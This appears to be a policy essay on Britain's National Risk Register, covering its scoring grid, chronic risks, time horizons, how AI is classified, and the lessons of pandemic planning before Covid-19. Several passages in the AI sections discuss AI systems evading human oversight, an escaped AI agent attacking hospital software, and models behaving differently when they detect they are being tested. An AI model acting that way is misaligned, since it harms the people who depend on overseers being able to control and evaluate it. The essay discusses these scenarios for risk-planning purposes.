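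The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or people's way of life over a long period. Examples in the guide to the 2026 edition include climate change, antimicrobial resistance (germs adapting to survive drugs) and the evolving impact of AI.

Officials used to assess acute and chronic risks together. The scenario for a chronic risk was an increase over a set period, such as a rise in modern slavery. They stopped assessing the two together in the 2022 NSRA, and the 2023 register left out scored entries for chronic risks. The government promised a separate process for them. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it a shame that the 2023 edition had not updated these entries, given how serious the risks were. The government published its first Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025, covering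 26 risks.

Separating chronic risks from acute ones makes the register easier to use. A fire brigade can rehearse its response to a flood, but antimicrobial resistance needs years of changes in how doctors and farmers use medicines. However, officials assess chronic risks by a different method, so a minister cannot use the register to check whether a chronic risk is more serious than a given flood or power cut.

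Chronic risks can also make acute ones worse. A pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that often follow a viral one. Each time they update the assessment, risk owners must now show how chronic risks affect their acute ones. This should help if the department responsible for the acute risk understands the chronic one.

### How the grid can mislead

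Suppose one disaster has a 3% chance of killing 2,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the *expected* deaths, meaning the average if the same period could be repeated many times:

$$0.03 \times 2{,}000 = 60 \qquad\qquad 0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000.$$

The second disaster has about 167 times as many expected deaths. But the top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so both score 5 for deaths. The first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 1. If both also score 5 for impact overall, the first will look more serious on the grid.

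Deaths are only one part of the overall score, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people but did little other damage might score 4 overall. The grid would then show that it had less impact than a disaster that scored 5, but not how much less, because no disaster can score more than 5. The upper limits of the first four bands for deaths are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If the bands continued this pattern, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but the pandemic scenario's 860,000 would score 9 and 10 million would score 10.

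In the 2026 grid, for example, the pandemic shares a cell with a failure of the water supply. Losing drinking water would be a national emergency, but the grid doesn't show that the pandemic scenario implies hundreds of thousands of deaths. Officials had put water failure in the lowest impact band in the 2023 edition, then moved it to the highest after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. They deserve credit for correcting the score, but a jump of four bands suggests that some other scores could be badly wrong too.

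In a 2008 paper, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He considered matrices "worse than useless" when the most severe hazards also tend to be the rarest, which is often true of national risks.

The British grid avoids some of these errors because both of its scales rise in roughly fivefold steps. Two risks in the same middle cell can differ in expected deaths by a factor of up to about 25, which is a wide range, but the cell still gives a rough idea of scale. The top row, which contains the largest dangers, has no such limit.

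Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, raised a more basic objection in a 2023 paper, arguing that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, including those that threaten humanity as a whole. They also showed that risk rankings change with the time horizon, the choice of scenario and the weight given to future harm. Even when they counted only harm to people alive at the time, the omitted risks appeared much more important than leaving them out would suggest.

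### A planning tool, not a forecast

The government's main reply to such criticism is that a register is a tool for planning. The 2023 edition states that its scenarios are not predictions and that officials do not try to capture every risk. They choose a representative set, so that the resulting plans will also help with emergencies nobody foresaw. On this view, the cap on the impact scale matters less than it seems, because 2,000 deaths would already require the national government to step in. A risk's position on the grid also does not determine its budget. The UK Government's early *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment* explained that "higher priority does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough money.

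This is a good answer to anyone who treats the register as a ranking of risks, but the government encourages people to use it that way. Its 2026 guide says the standard scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The guide also lists the most significant risks based on likelihood and impact. If people use the scores to set priorities, errors in the scores matter, whatever the register's intended purpose.

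Generic plans also have limits. Mortuary capacity for 2,000 bodies would be of little use in a disaster that killed 10 million people, many of them doctors and emergency workers. And a plan for dealing with consequences does nothing to prevent the cause, which is a serious gap for any disaster a country could not recover from.

Critics do not agree on what should replace the grid. The expected-deaths calculation needs a probability for the rare disaster. The 0.1% above is invented, and an official might have no better way to get a figure. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* therefore recommends, as one of its principles, that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, "with less focus on likelihood". The Cabinet Office commissioned the Academy in January 2021 to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA.

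That would stop officials from neglecting a severe danger only because they had guessed that its probability was low. But they cannot ignore likelihood entirely, or invented catastrophes would top the list. One way to narrow the choice is to consider preparedness as well. A witness to a House of Lords inquiry pointed out that a risk can sit in the top right-hand corner of the grid and still be easy to mitigate, so the grid does not show where an extra million pounds would do the most good.

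### How far ahead should officials look?

The House of Lords inquiry's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), was harsher than the Academy's. After reading a restricted version of the NSRA, the committee members concluded that the government's process failed to account for long-term and linked risks, had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks", and could create false confidence about priorities. Lord Browne, a member of the committee, later endorsed ControlAI's campaign.

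The NSRA looked only two years ahead at the time. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by Toby Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer, urged the government to look "well beyond two years". Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a January 2023 debate in which peers discussed a report by the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. One committee member quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the committee's inquiry: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Another member, the astronomer Lord Rees, said that two years was not enough when threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks were rising every year.

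When a threat is rising, its likelihood score depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose a danger has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, and that chance doubles every year. Over two years the total chance is 0.3%, which scores 2 for likelihood. Over five years it is 3.1%, which scores 3. Over ten years it is 72%, which is far into the top band.

The same example shows why officials are reluctant to look further ahead. If the yearly chance grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, the ten-year total is 11%. The total depends mostly on the assumed growth rate, which nobody can measure for a new technology. A ten-year score could therefore easily reflect the assessor's opinions more than the evidence.

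The government compromised by extending the period for non-malicious risks to five years, on the grounds that officials could assess them confidently over that time, while keeping two years for malicious ones. According to Hansard, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who answered the debate, accepted that the main focus was on the next five years. The compromise does not fully answer Rees, because both of his examples can be malicious and so may still get only two years. Officials could publish a rough indication of whether each risk is rising or falling beside its score, which would warn readers about a growing threat without requiring a number for 2036.

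### Secrecy and linked risks

The Lords committee also criticised an "unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy". Local emergency planners, volunteers and businesses struggled to get the information they needed to prepare. The government disclosed much more in the 2023 register. It followed the structure of the classified assessment for the first time and included 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that Mercer led.

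Some information is still missing, partly because a precise account of a power station's weaknesses would help an attacker. In the 2023 edition, officials grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its risks' scores. A group of two risks with impacts of 5 and 3 would therefore appear as a 4, and a reader could not tell that one of them was catastrophic.

The complaint about linked risks has been harder to resolve. The older method scored only single events, although risk owners were asked to identify two kinds of connection between risks. *Linked* risks share a cause or trigger one another, as when a storm causes a flood. *Compound* risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when snow arrives during a fuel shortage.

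Treating connected events as independent can make the chance of both happening look far too low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a national power cut has a 2% chance and a water supply failure has a 10% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.2%. But water companies need electricity. If a national power cut nearly always stopped the water too, the chance of both would be close to 2%, ten times as high.

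In July 2025 the UK Government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office was developing software to analyse the connections between risks, and that it planned to give other departments access. Sixteen months later, a different Lords committee found in *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026) that plans were still largely out of date, because they dealt with emergencies such as a power cut or a cyberattack one at a time, and not with several that happen together or set each other off. The two reports are compatible, because the 2025 reform improves what officials know about connections, while the 2026 report mostly concerns the plans that should be based on that knowledge.

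### More than one scenario

A single worst-case scenario can also lead planners to prepare for the wrong version of a disaster. Before Covid-19, Britain's pandemic scenario was based on influenza. Officials have since replaced it with a more general one and widened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends considering several scenarios for each risk. One of its examples is the operator of Britain's electricity system, which plans investment around four different futures for energy supply and demand. The Academy also suggests "red teaming", in which people try to find the flaws in a plan.

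In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government agreed with "the spirit" of the 2021 committee's report, but it has only slowly accepted the case for multiple scenarios. By July 2025 it was working with the Academy on a pilot to assess the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios. A year later the Cabinet Office was reviewing the NSRA's method again, partly to consider multiple scenarios for each risk, and expected to make changes from 2027. More scenarios create more work for risk owners and make the register harder to read. They are probably worth including for a poorly understood danger, because nobody knows which version to expect.

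### The American contrast

In an earlier US national risk assessment, officials recorded low, best and high estimates of how often an event would happen and how much harm it would do. These estimates show the uncertainty more clearly than a single score and let readers distinguish thousands of deaths from millions.

Congress later asked for a separate assessment of the largest dangers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. RAND's resulting assessment (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

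The American definitions start from the scale of the harm, whereas anyone proposing a risk for the British register must also show that the event is likely enough within a few years. Assessing catastrophic risks separately lets analysts avoid rating a supervolcano and a rail accident on the same five-point scale. But a separate assessment is less useful to a local emergency planner, who can do much more about a flood than about a supervolcano.

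## Where does AI appear in national risk registers?

Britain's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk and as something that makes other dangers worse, especially cyberattacks. AI has no entry or score of its own. Loss of control appears in a separate register of AI risks, which ministers have described to Parliament only in outline. American documents feature AI more prominently, though they serve different purposes.

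### From a passing mention to a chapter

Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden wrote in his foreword to the 2023 register that technologies such as AI were "transforming our world" and bringing opportunities and risks. None of the register's 89 entries was about AI, but a short passage on chronic risks mentioned it. According to Tech Monitor, the passage described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples.

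Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported only the first half of that description and contrasted AI with immediate dangers such as terrorist attacks. Ministers have since used the "chronic" label too. It fits a loss of control in which people gradually stop checking what AI systems decide, but not one in which an AI agent spreads through hospital software over a weekend, which would be an acute risk.

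The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) also had 89 risks and no AI entry. But officials now reassess risks as the evidence changes instead of waiting for a full review of the register, which makes new entries easier to add.

The UK government gave AI much more space in its separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The four-page chapter on AI concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems. It warns that biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, that automation could reduce employment and tax revenue, and that criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material. It also covers disinformation, privacy, copyright, energy use and "data poisoning", in which someone inserts harmful material into a system's training data. A diagram links AI to acute risks in the register. For example, AI might help someone design a biological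 weapon or carry out a more sophisticated cyberattack.

The chapter does not name loss of control. It comes closest in its opening definition, which includes the risk of rapid advances outpacing safety measures. The chapter's two longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. In almost all of its examples, the harm comes from people using AI badly or from flawed data, not from a system that evades its operators.

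The officials who wrote the analysis may have left out loss of control because they considered it too remote. Even in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that it was not yet feasible. But the analysis encourages organisations to imagine how its risks could develop over 20 years or more, so remoteness is a poor reason to leave a danger out.

Its advice on running these exercises is mixed. It warns groups against concentrating on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", a warning that could discourage them from discussing extreme risks, but it also tells them not to limit themselves to what seems likely. In its response to the 2023 register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had recommended that the new process look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. On AI, the government largely followed the recommendation to look further ahead but not the one to include extreme risks.

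The chapter also has no likelihood or impact scores. The government argues that chronic risks are too systemic and long-lasting for the usual probability-based methods to work well. This is reasonable for an effect such as job losses, which has no single starting date, but less convincing for a sudden loss of control, which officials could describe as an event even if they could not say how likely it was.

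The analysis may also go out of date. It describes itself as a snapshot, and the government plans to replace it before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

### The register of AI risks that few people have seen

In a written question on 20 February 2026, a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied five days later, did not say whether it would. He said that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered it. He added that the science department had its own AI Risk Register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

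The chronic risks chapter does not cover loss of control, so the first part of this answer does not help someone worried about that risk. The second part is more informative because it confirms that officials have recorded and track at least one scenario in which people lose control of AI.

The science department introduced this register in 2023. The Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, maintains it. According to Saqib Bhatti, then a minister in the department, the team also identifies which part of government is responsible for each risk. Loss of control may therefore already have a risk owner.

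But the public can't check what the AI register contains. In early 2024 a parliamentarian asked how many risks were in it. The answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, gave no number but said that the department would begin publishing the register that spring. In September, after the July general election, the new government was asked in another written question whether it planned to introduce an AI risk register. Feryal Clark replied that one had existed since the previous year. In their answers, neither Clark nor Jarvis repeated the promise to publish it.

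The September question shows a practical problem with secrecy. If a parliamentarian interested enough to ask about an AI risk register doesn't know it exists, a hospital manager is unlikely to be using it to prepare. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed scenario could reveal weaknesses in real systems. But the National Risk Register has the same problem when it covers power stations, and the government publishes a version with the sensitive details removed.

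Four MPs from four parties made a similar complaint in an April 2026 letter (Berry, 2026). They wrote that the published summary of chronic risks gave little idea of what the government was doing about them or whether it would work. They asked for the analysis behind several technology risks, including AI, and accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret. One of the four, Ben Lake, also supports ControlAI's statement. But the letter was mainly about foreign governments interfering with British digital systems, so it is not evidence that all four were worried about losing control of AI.

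The science department received related questions on the same day as the Cabinet Office, including one about what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. Narayan replied that the AI Security Institute was studying whether AI systems could evade human control, and that a project worth up to £27 million was funding research into systems that behave as intended. He did not name a committee, lead official or emergency plan. Research could make loss of control less likely, but it does not determine who would take charge if it happened.

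In another reply the same day, he said that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress". Ministers were therefore taking the subject seriously in public, but they were much less specific about who would do what.

### What changed in the 2026 register

The government published the next register in July 2026, less than five months after Jarvis's answer. Darren Jones, the minister who presented it, told Parliament that the speed of AI development demanded attention.

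The accompanying guide lists AI as a chronic risk. It also says that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. Risk owners must show how chronic risks affect their entries, so the team responsible for the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital should consider whether AI would help the attacker.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks. They include cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems, which the announcement links to the rapid spread of increasingly sophisticated AI. Another, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. That entry is relevant to AI because it concerns a technical failure that spreads widely without anyone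 intending harm.

The UK Government and the Cabinet Office describe seven additions to the 2026 register, and none is about loss of control. The 2025 register had 89 risks, none of them about AI. Adding the seven and removing one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, gives the 95 in the 2026 edition, so there is no other addition that could be about loss of control. Loss of control could still be mentioned within another entry, or be a scenario in the classified NSRA that the government has chosen not to publish.

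Two months after presenting the register, Jones had left the Cabinet Office and was calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. The government's language also changed soon afterwards. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined "AI loss of control risk" as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan had not given a definition when a parliamentarian asked for one in February.

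The same announcement said that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond. Such an incident would be an acute risk under the government's own definitions.

### How other governments classify AI

AI is a separate subject in at least two US national assessments. In one of them, a 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks, RAND considered how AI could make other catastrophes more likely and whether AI systems could disempower people. Britain's chapter on AI does not cover disempowerment.

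The other is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It has a section on AI in a chapter on "technological challenges", separate from its sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The report mainly covers threats expected within the next year, so the intelligence agencies did not regard AI as only a long-term concern.

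Other American officials treat AI much as the British register does. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, says that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. It describes a widespread attack in February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into several poorly protected devices. It also identifies a trend towards AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with very little human help. These are examples of misuse rather than loss of control, because a person still chose to attack.

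| Document | Where AI appears | Purpose of the document |
|---|---|---|
| UK Government, 2023 register | Short passage on chronic risks | Planning for emergencies |
| UK Government, *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Chapter that does not name loss of control | Preparing for long-term change |
| UK science department, AI Risk Register | Individual AI risks, including loss of control | Tracking AI risks inside government |
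| UK Government, 2026 register | Chronic risk that also worsens acute ones | Planning for emergencies |
| RAND, 2024 assessment | One of six catastrophic risks | Assessing threats to civilisation |
| ODNI, 2026 threat assessment | Separate section | Warning of threats mainly in the next year |

The purposes in the last column explain much of the difference. Analysts who set out to study threats to civilisation will naturally consider AI, while emergency planners start with events that would require ambulances, generators or temporary housing. A country may therefore leave AI out of its risk assessment without having dismissed it. Canada's first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods, so the absence of AI is weak evidence of what Canadian officials thought of it.

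### Should loss of control have its own entry?

Supporters of a separate acute entry can argue that it would provide a risk owner, a scenario and a basis for planning. The science department's AI register may already provide the first two, so the main gain would be that more people could use them. Local emergency planners, hospitals and businesses work from the National Risk Register, and they cannot prepare for a scenario they are not allowed to read. A named owner would also give MPs somebody to question when preparations fall behind.

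Leaving a risk out also influences readers. The 2025 register has entries for volcanic eruptions and African horse sickness, a disease that does not infect people, but none for loss of control over AI. A reader could reasonably conclude that the government considers loss of control less serious, when officials may not have known how to score it.

The main difficulty is scoring. The grid measures likelihood and harm, and the House of Lords Library says both are uncertain for loss of control. Surveys of informed people are of limited help. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of American respondents put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of those surveyed have worked in the Defense Department. British officials would need to know what period an answer of 10% covered before they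 could turn it into a score.

If it meant 10% over five years, the risk would score 4 for likelihood. If it meant 10% over 20 years and the yearly chance stayed the same, the five-year chance would be

$$1 - 0.9^{5/20} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6%, which scores 3. If it meant 10% over a century, the five-year chance would be about 0.5%, which scores 2. The yearly chance would probably not stay the same for a technology that is changing this fast, so even a stated period would leave a lot to guesswork.

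Still, the register already scores dangers that have never happened. The 2026 grid includes "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, although no country has ever fired a nuclear weapon by miscalculation. To assess that risk, officials can draw on decades of research and some well-documented near misses. There is far less evidence of this kind for AI, though AISI's July 2026 test and the attack on Hugging Face provide some.

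Officials can also assess risks without relying on past frequency. For deliberate attacks, they assess intent, capability and vulnerability. These correspond fairly closely to the three conditions for loss of control of an AI system: a tendency to act against operators' wishes, the necessary abilities, and access. The same method could apply to a system without human-like intentions, because officials could assess how it tends to behave.

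However, the method would depend on the quality of the evidence. Intelligence agencies can study a terrorist group's messages and past attacks, but researchers who study an AI system have to rely heavily on tests, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. An official could therefore fill in all three parts of the assessment and still have little confidence in the result.

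Critics of a separate entry for AI may worry about false precision. A dot on an official risk grid looks authoritative, and a campaigner or a company could quote it without the caveats. Officials publish a confidence rating and lines showing the uncertainty, but people who share a picture of the grid may not explain either.

They could avoid this by publishing an entry without a score. In the 2025 register, they kept the entry for a malicious drone incident but removed its grid. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* went further: it lists end-to-end encryption as a risk but says the analysis is still under review. Either approach would let officials describe a loss-of-control scenario before they agreed on its likelihood. But readers could not compare it with other risks, and a department competing for money might find an unscored danger easy to postpone.

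The other main objection is that the register already covers the consequences. An AI agent that escaped its operators would probably do damage by breaking into computers, and the register has entries for cyberattacks on hospitals, transport, water and much else. If a hospital loses its patient records, staff need paper forms whether a criminal or an AI agent deleted the records. One of the register's basic principles is to plan for consequences that many risks share, and a separate entry for every possible cause would soon make it unusable.

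Berry and her colleagues answered a version of this objection in their letter, arguing that interference by a foreign government deserves its own entry because the remedies are different. A backup system helps in an ordinary cyberattack, but if a foreign government has cut off a supplier, the backup must not depend on technology from the same country.

Loss of control passes the same test in some respects. Police and diplomats can try to arrest, deter or negotiate with human attackers, but if an AI agent acts alone, there may be nobody to arrest or negotiate with. Defenders might also have to stop using their own AI tools. The British government is expanding its use of the most advanced AI in its cyber defences, after two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. If the escaped agent ran on the same model as those defences, officials would need to know whether they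 could still trust them, and how to manage without them if not. A plan for an ordinary cyberattack is unlikely to cover that.

This is a good reason to write a separate scenario, but it does not prove that the scenario needs its own entry. Officials could add a variation to the existing cyber entries, as they already do for some other risks. That would be quicker and would not require a new score, but it would make cyber specialists responsible for a problem that may depend on how developers train their models, which the specialists do not control.

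A new entry would cover only part of what people fear. The register exists to help people respond to emergencies and recover from them, and nobody could recover from human extinction. Its reasonable worst-case scenarios also exclude highly unlikely extremes. An entry would therefore have to describe what Apollo Research calls a bounded loss of control, which people could still contain. Politicians and others could support planning for that even if they consider extinction far-fetched. Those who fear extinction might support it too, but they would have reason to worry that ministers would mistake the register's scenario for the worst that could happen.

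## Does listing a risk lead governments to prepare for it?

Giving loss of control its own entry in a risk register matters only if an entry changes what a government does. The best-documented test is pandemic influenza, which was at the top of Britain's risk registers for a decade before Covid-19. Officials planned and rehearsed a response, and the rehearsal exposed serious gaps. They had not closed most of those gaps when a different virus arrived in 2020.

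### What Britain had prepared for

The fullest account is *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), which gives the first findings of the public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. Britain's only national pandemic plan was an influenza strategy that the Department of Health published in 2011. Applied to the 2020 population, its planning assumptions implied up to 837,500 deaths. Those assumptions were similar to the ones in the later registers.

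The planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Hallett points out that when officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them. The planners thought a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain. They wanted healthy people to carry on as normally as possible and expected to rely on voluntary advice. They did not consider suppression, which means reducing infections enough to reverse the spread.

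Officials also assessed the risk of a new infectious disease other than influenza, but only as a small outbreak. The 2019 assessment put the worst case at 200 deaths, against 820,000 for influenza. The health department had based the smaller figure on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003. Its scientific advisers had called an outbreak of that size likely, but had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Officials never wrote a scenario for a non-influenza pandemic such as Covid-19.

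The risk assessments were unreliable even for the small outbreak. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in them that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, and apparently nobody checked the claim in those 11 years. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received one, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

In October 2016 the government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons took part. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when a vaccine was on order but not yet available and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths were possible. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency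 committee.

Public Health England's exercise report, *Annex B* (2020), describes Britain's emergency command structures as a sound basis for a response, but concludes that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Some organisations had no plans, or had plans so new that staff had not trained to use them. The 2011 strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local responders relied on colleagues who remembered the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, and that memory was fading. They also doubted that care homes and other social care services could look after the patients hospitals intended to discharge.

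The exercise was set close to the government's worst case, so it was likely to expose weaknesses. Six of the eight local forums had also rehearsed their pandemic plans since 2014, so some of the planning was real. The more serious limitation was that the exercise began in the seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody had to work out how to stop it at the beginning.

An earlier exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer to that problem. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases. The exercise produced 12 actions. One was a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak in 2015, and another was a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. According to Hallett, the health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone and did not complete either of these two.

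### What happened to the 22 lessons

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the exercise, and Prime Minister Theresa May noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee agreed that officials should plan for a range of possible pandemics and consider more radical ways to control transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but left both tasks out of its work plan.

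The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the board was already behind, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* states more favourably that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because an official can take an action forward without finishing it. The official tracking document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, matched the lessons to two influenza programmes and to organisations' "business-as-usual" work. A lesson could therefore have work listed against it while the gap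 it described remained. An MP who hears that a government has "taken forward" a recommendation should ask what people can now do that they could not do before.

The exercise did lead to some action. Officials drafted emergency legislation, which reportedly became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill that MPs passed in March 2020, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*. They also completed some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. During the exercise, officials asked Health Secretary Jeremy Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country because they said this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new protocols for such decisions.

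Some of the work done by staff who moved to Yellowhammer was also useful for pandemic planning. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that the operation had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and understood its supply chains better. Dowden was defending a decision his own department had made, but other witnesses also described the improvements in stocks and supply chains.

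Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of all its past exercises. Fully acting on the lessons of Cygnus alone would probably have achieved less. It would have helped hospitals and care services to expand and local planners to coordinate, but it would probably not have produced mass testing or contact tracing, because the exercise did not include either.

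### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She criticises officials for planning for influenza to the exclusion of everything else, although SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. One expert witness told her that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. She does not blame officials for putting influenza first, because experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat, and she accepts that it still is.

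The same witness and a colleague also wrote that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to have been fully prepared for an epidemic of this size caused by an unknown pathogen. Hallett agrees with that too, so her criticism is narrower than the headline. Officials could have written a scenario for a pandemic caused by a new pathogen, and built testing and tracing that could expand, without foreseeing Covid-19 itself.

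Her finding on prevention is more relevant to registers. The influenza scenario assumed that nobody had slowed the disease, and planners then treated the deaths as something to manage rather than prevent. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so it suited him to blame a doctrine he had inherited.

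Sir Mark Walport's evidence is stronger because he raised the problem before the pandemic. In October 2013, as the government's chief scientific adviser, he wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to plan how to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but only "variably" to prevent them. He raised it with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record. Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed with the criticism. He thought the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

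Hallett also blames *groupthink*, in which members of a group stop questioning their shared assumptions. Cameron, Hunt and the former chancellor George Osborne cited it. Two witnesses rejected this explanation, including Dame Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency. Former ministers have an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that spreads the blame widely. Hallett also concedes that the word only describes an outcome.

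She is more specific about how scientists came to give advice. Expert committees mostly answered the questions the health department sent them. The chair of the vaccination committee could not recall the department ever asking it to consider pandemics other than influenza, although its members had the expertise. Members of the committee on new respiratory viruses said that ministers and officials filled its agendas. The choice of scenario had therefore narrowed the questions put to scientists as well as the plans, and those best placed to notice the omission had little opportunity to raise it.

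### Second in the world

Outsiders also thought the UK was well prepared. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, ranked it second overall, behind the United States, and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that the index had "proved a very poor indicator of outcomes".

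Researchers who tested the index across countries have not all agreed with him. In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared wealthy countries' scores with their early results against Covid-19 and found that the scores did not predict performance. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for the age of each country's population and for uncounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had helped create the index, which is a reason for caution, but the adjustments are sensible. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, and rich countries have more older people and count deaths more completely, so a raw comparison makes rich countries look worse.

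A score can be mildly informative across countries and still mislead a government that ranks near the top. Ministers took Britain's high ranking as reassurance, but nobody had asked exactly what the country was prepared to do.

Britain's problem was not a lack of attention either. In a comparison of countries' national security documents carried by WiredGov, Britain mentioned pandemics more often than the others and was the only one to mention SARS as well as influenza. The countries that later impressed the inquiry had learned from experience. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand quickly, and it used them in January 2020.

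### The money that followed Covid-19

Since the pandemic, the British government has spent much more on preparing for another. In its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, it promised a system for monitoring biological threats in real time, regular exercises and a dedicated minister who would report to Parliament. Hallett welcomed the strategy but criticised its lack of deadlines, because without them neither the public nor the officials responsible could tell whether the government had failed.

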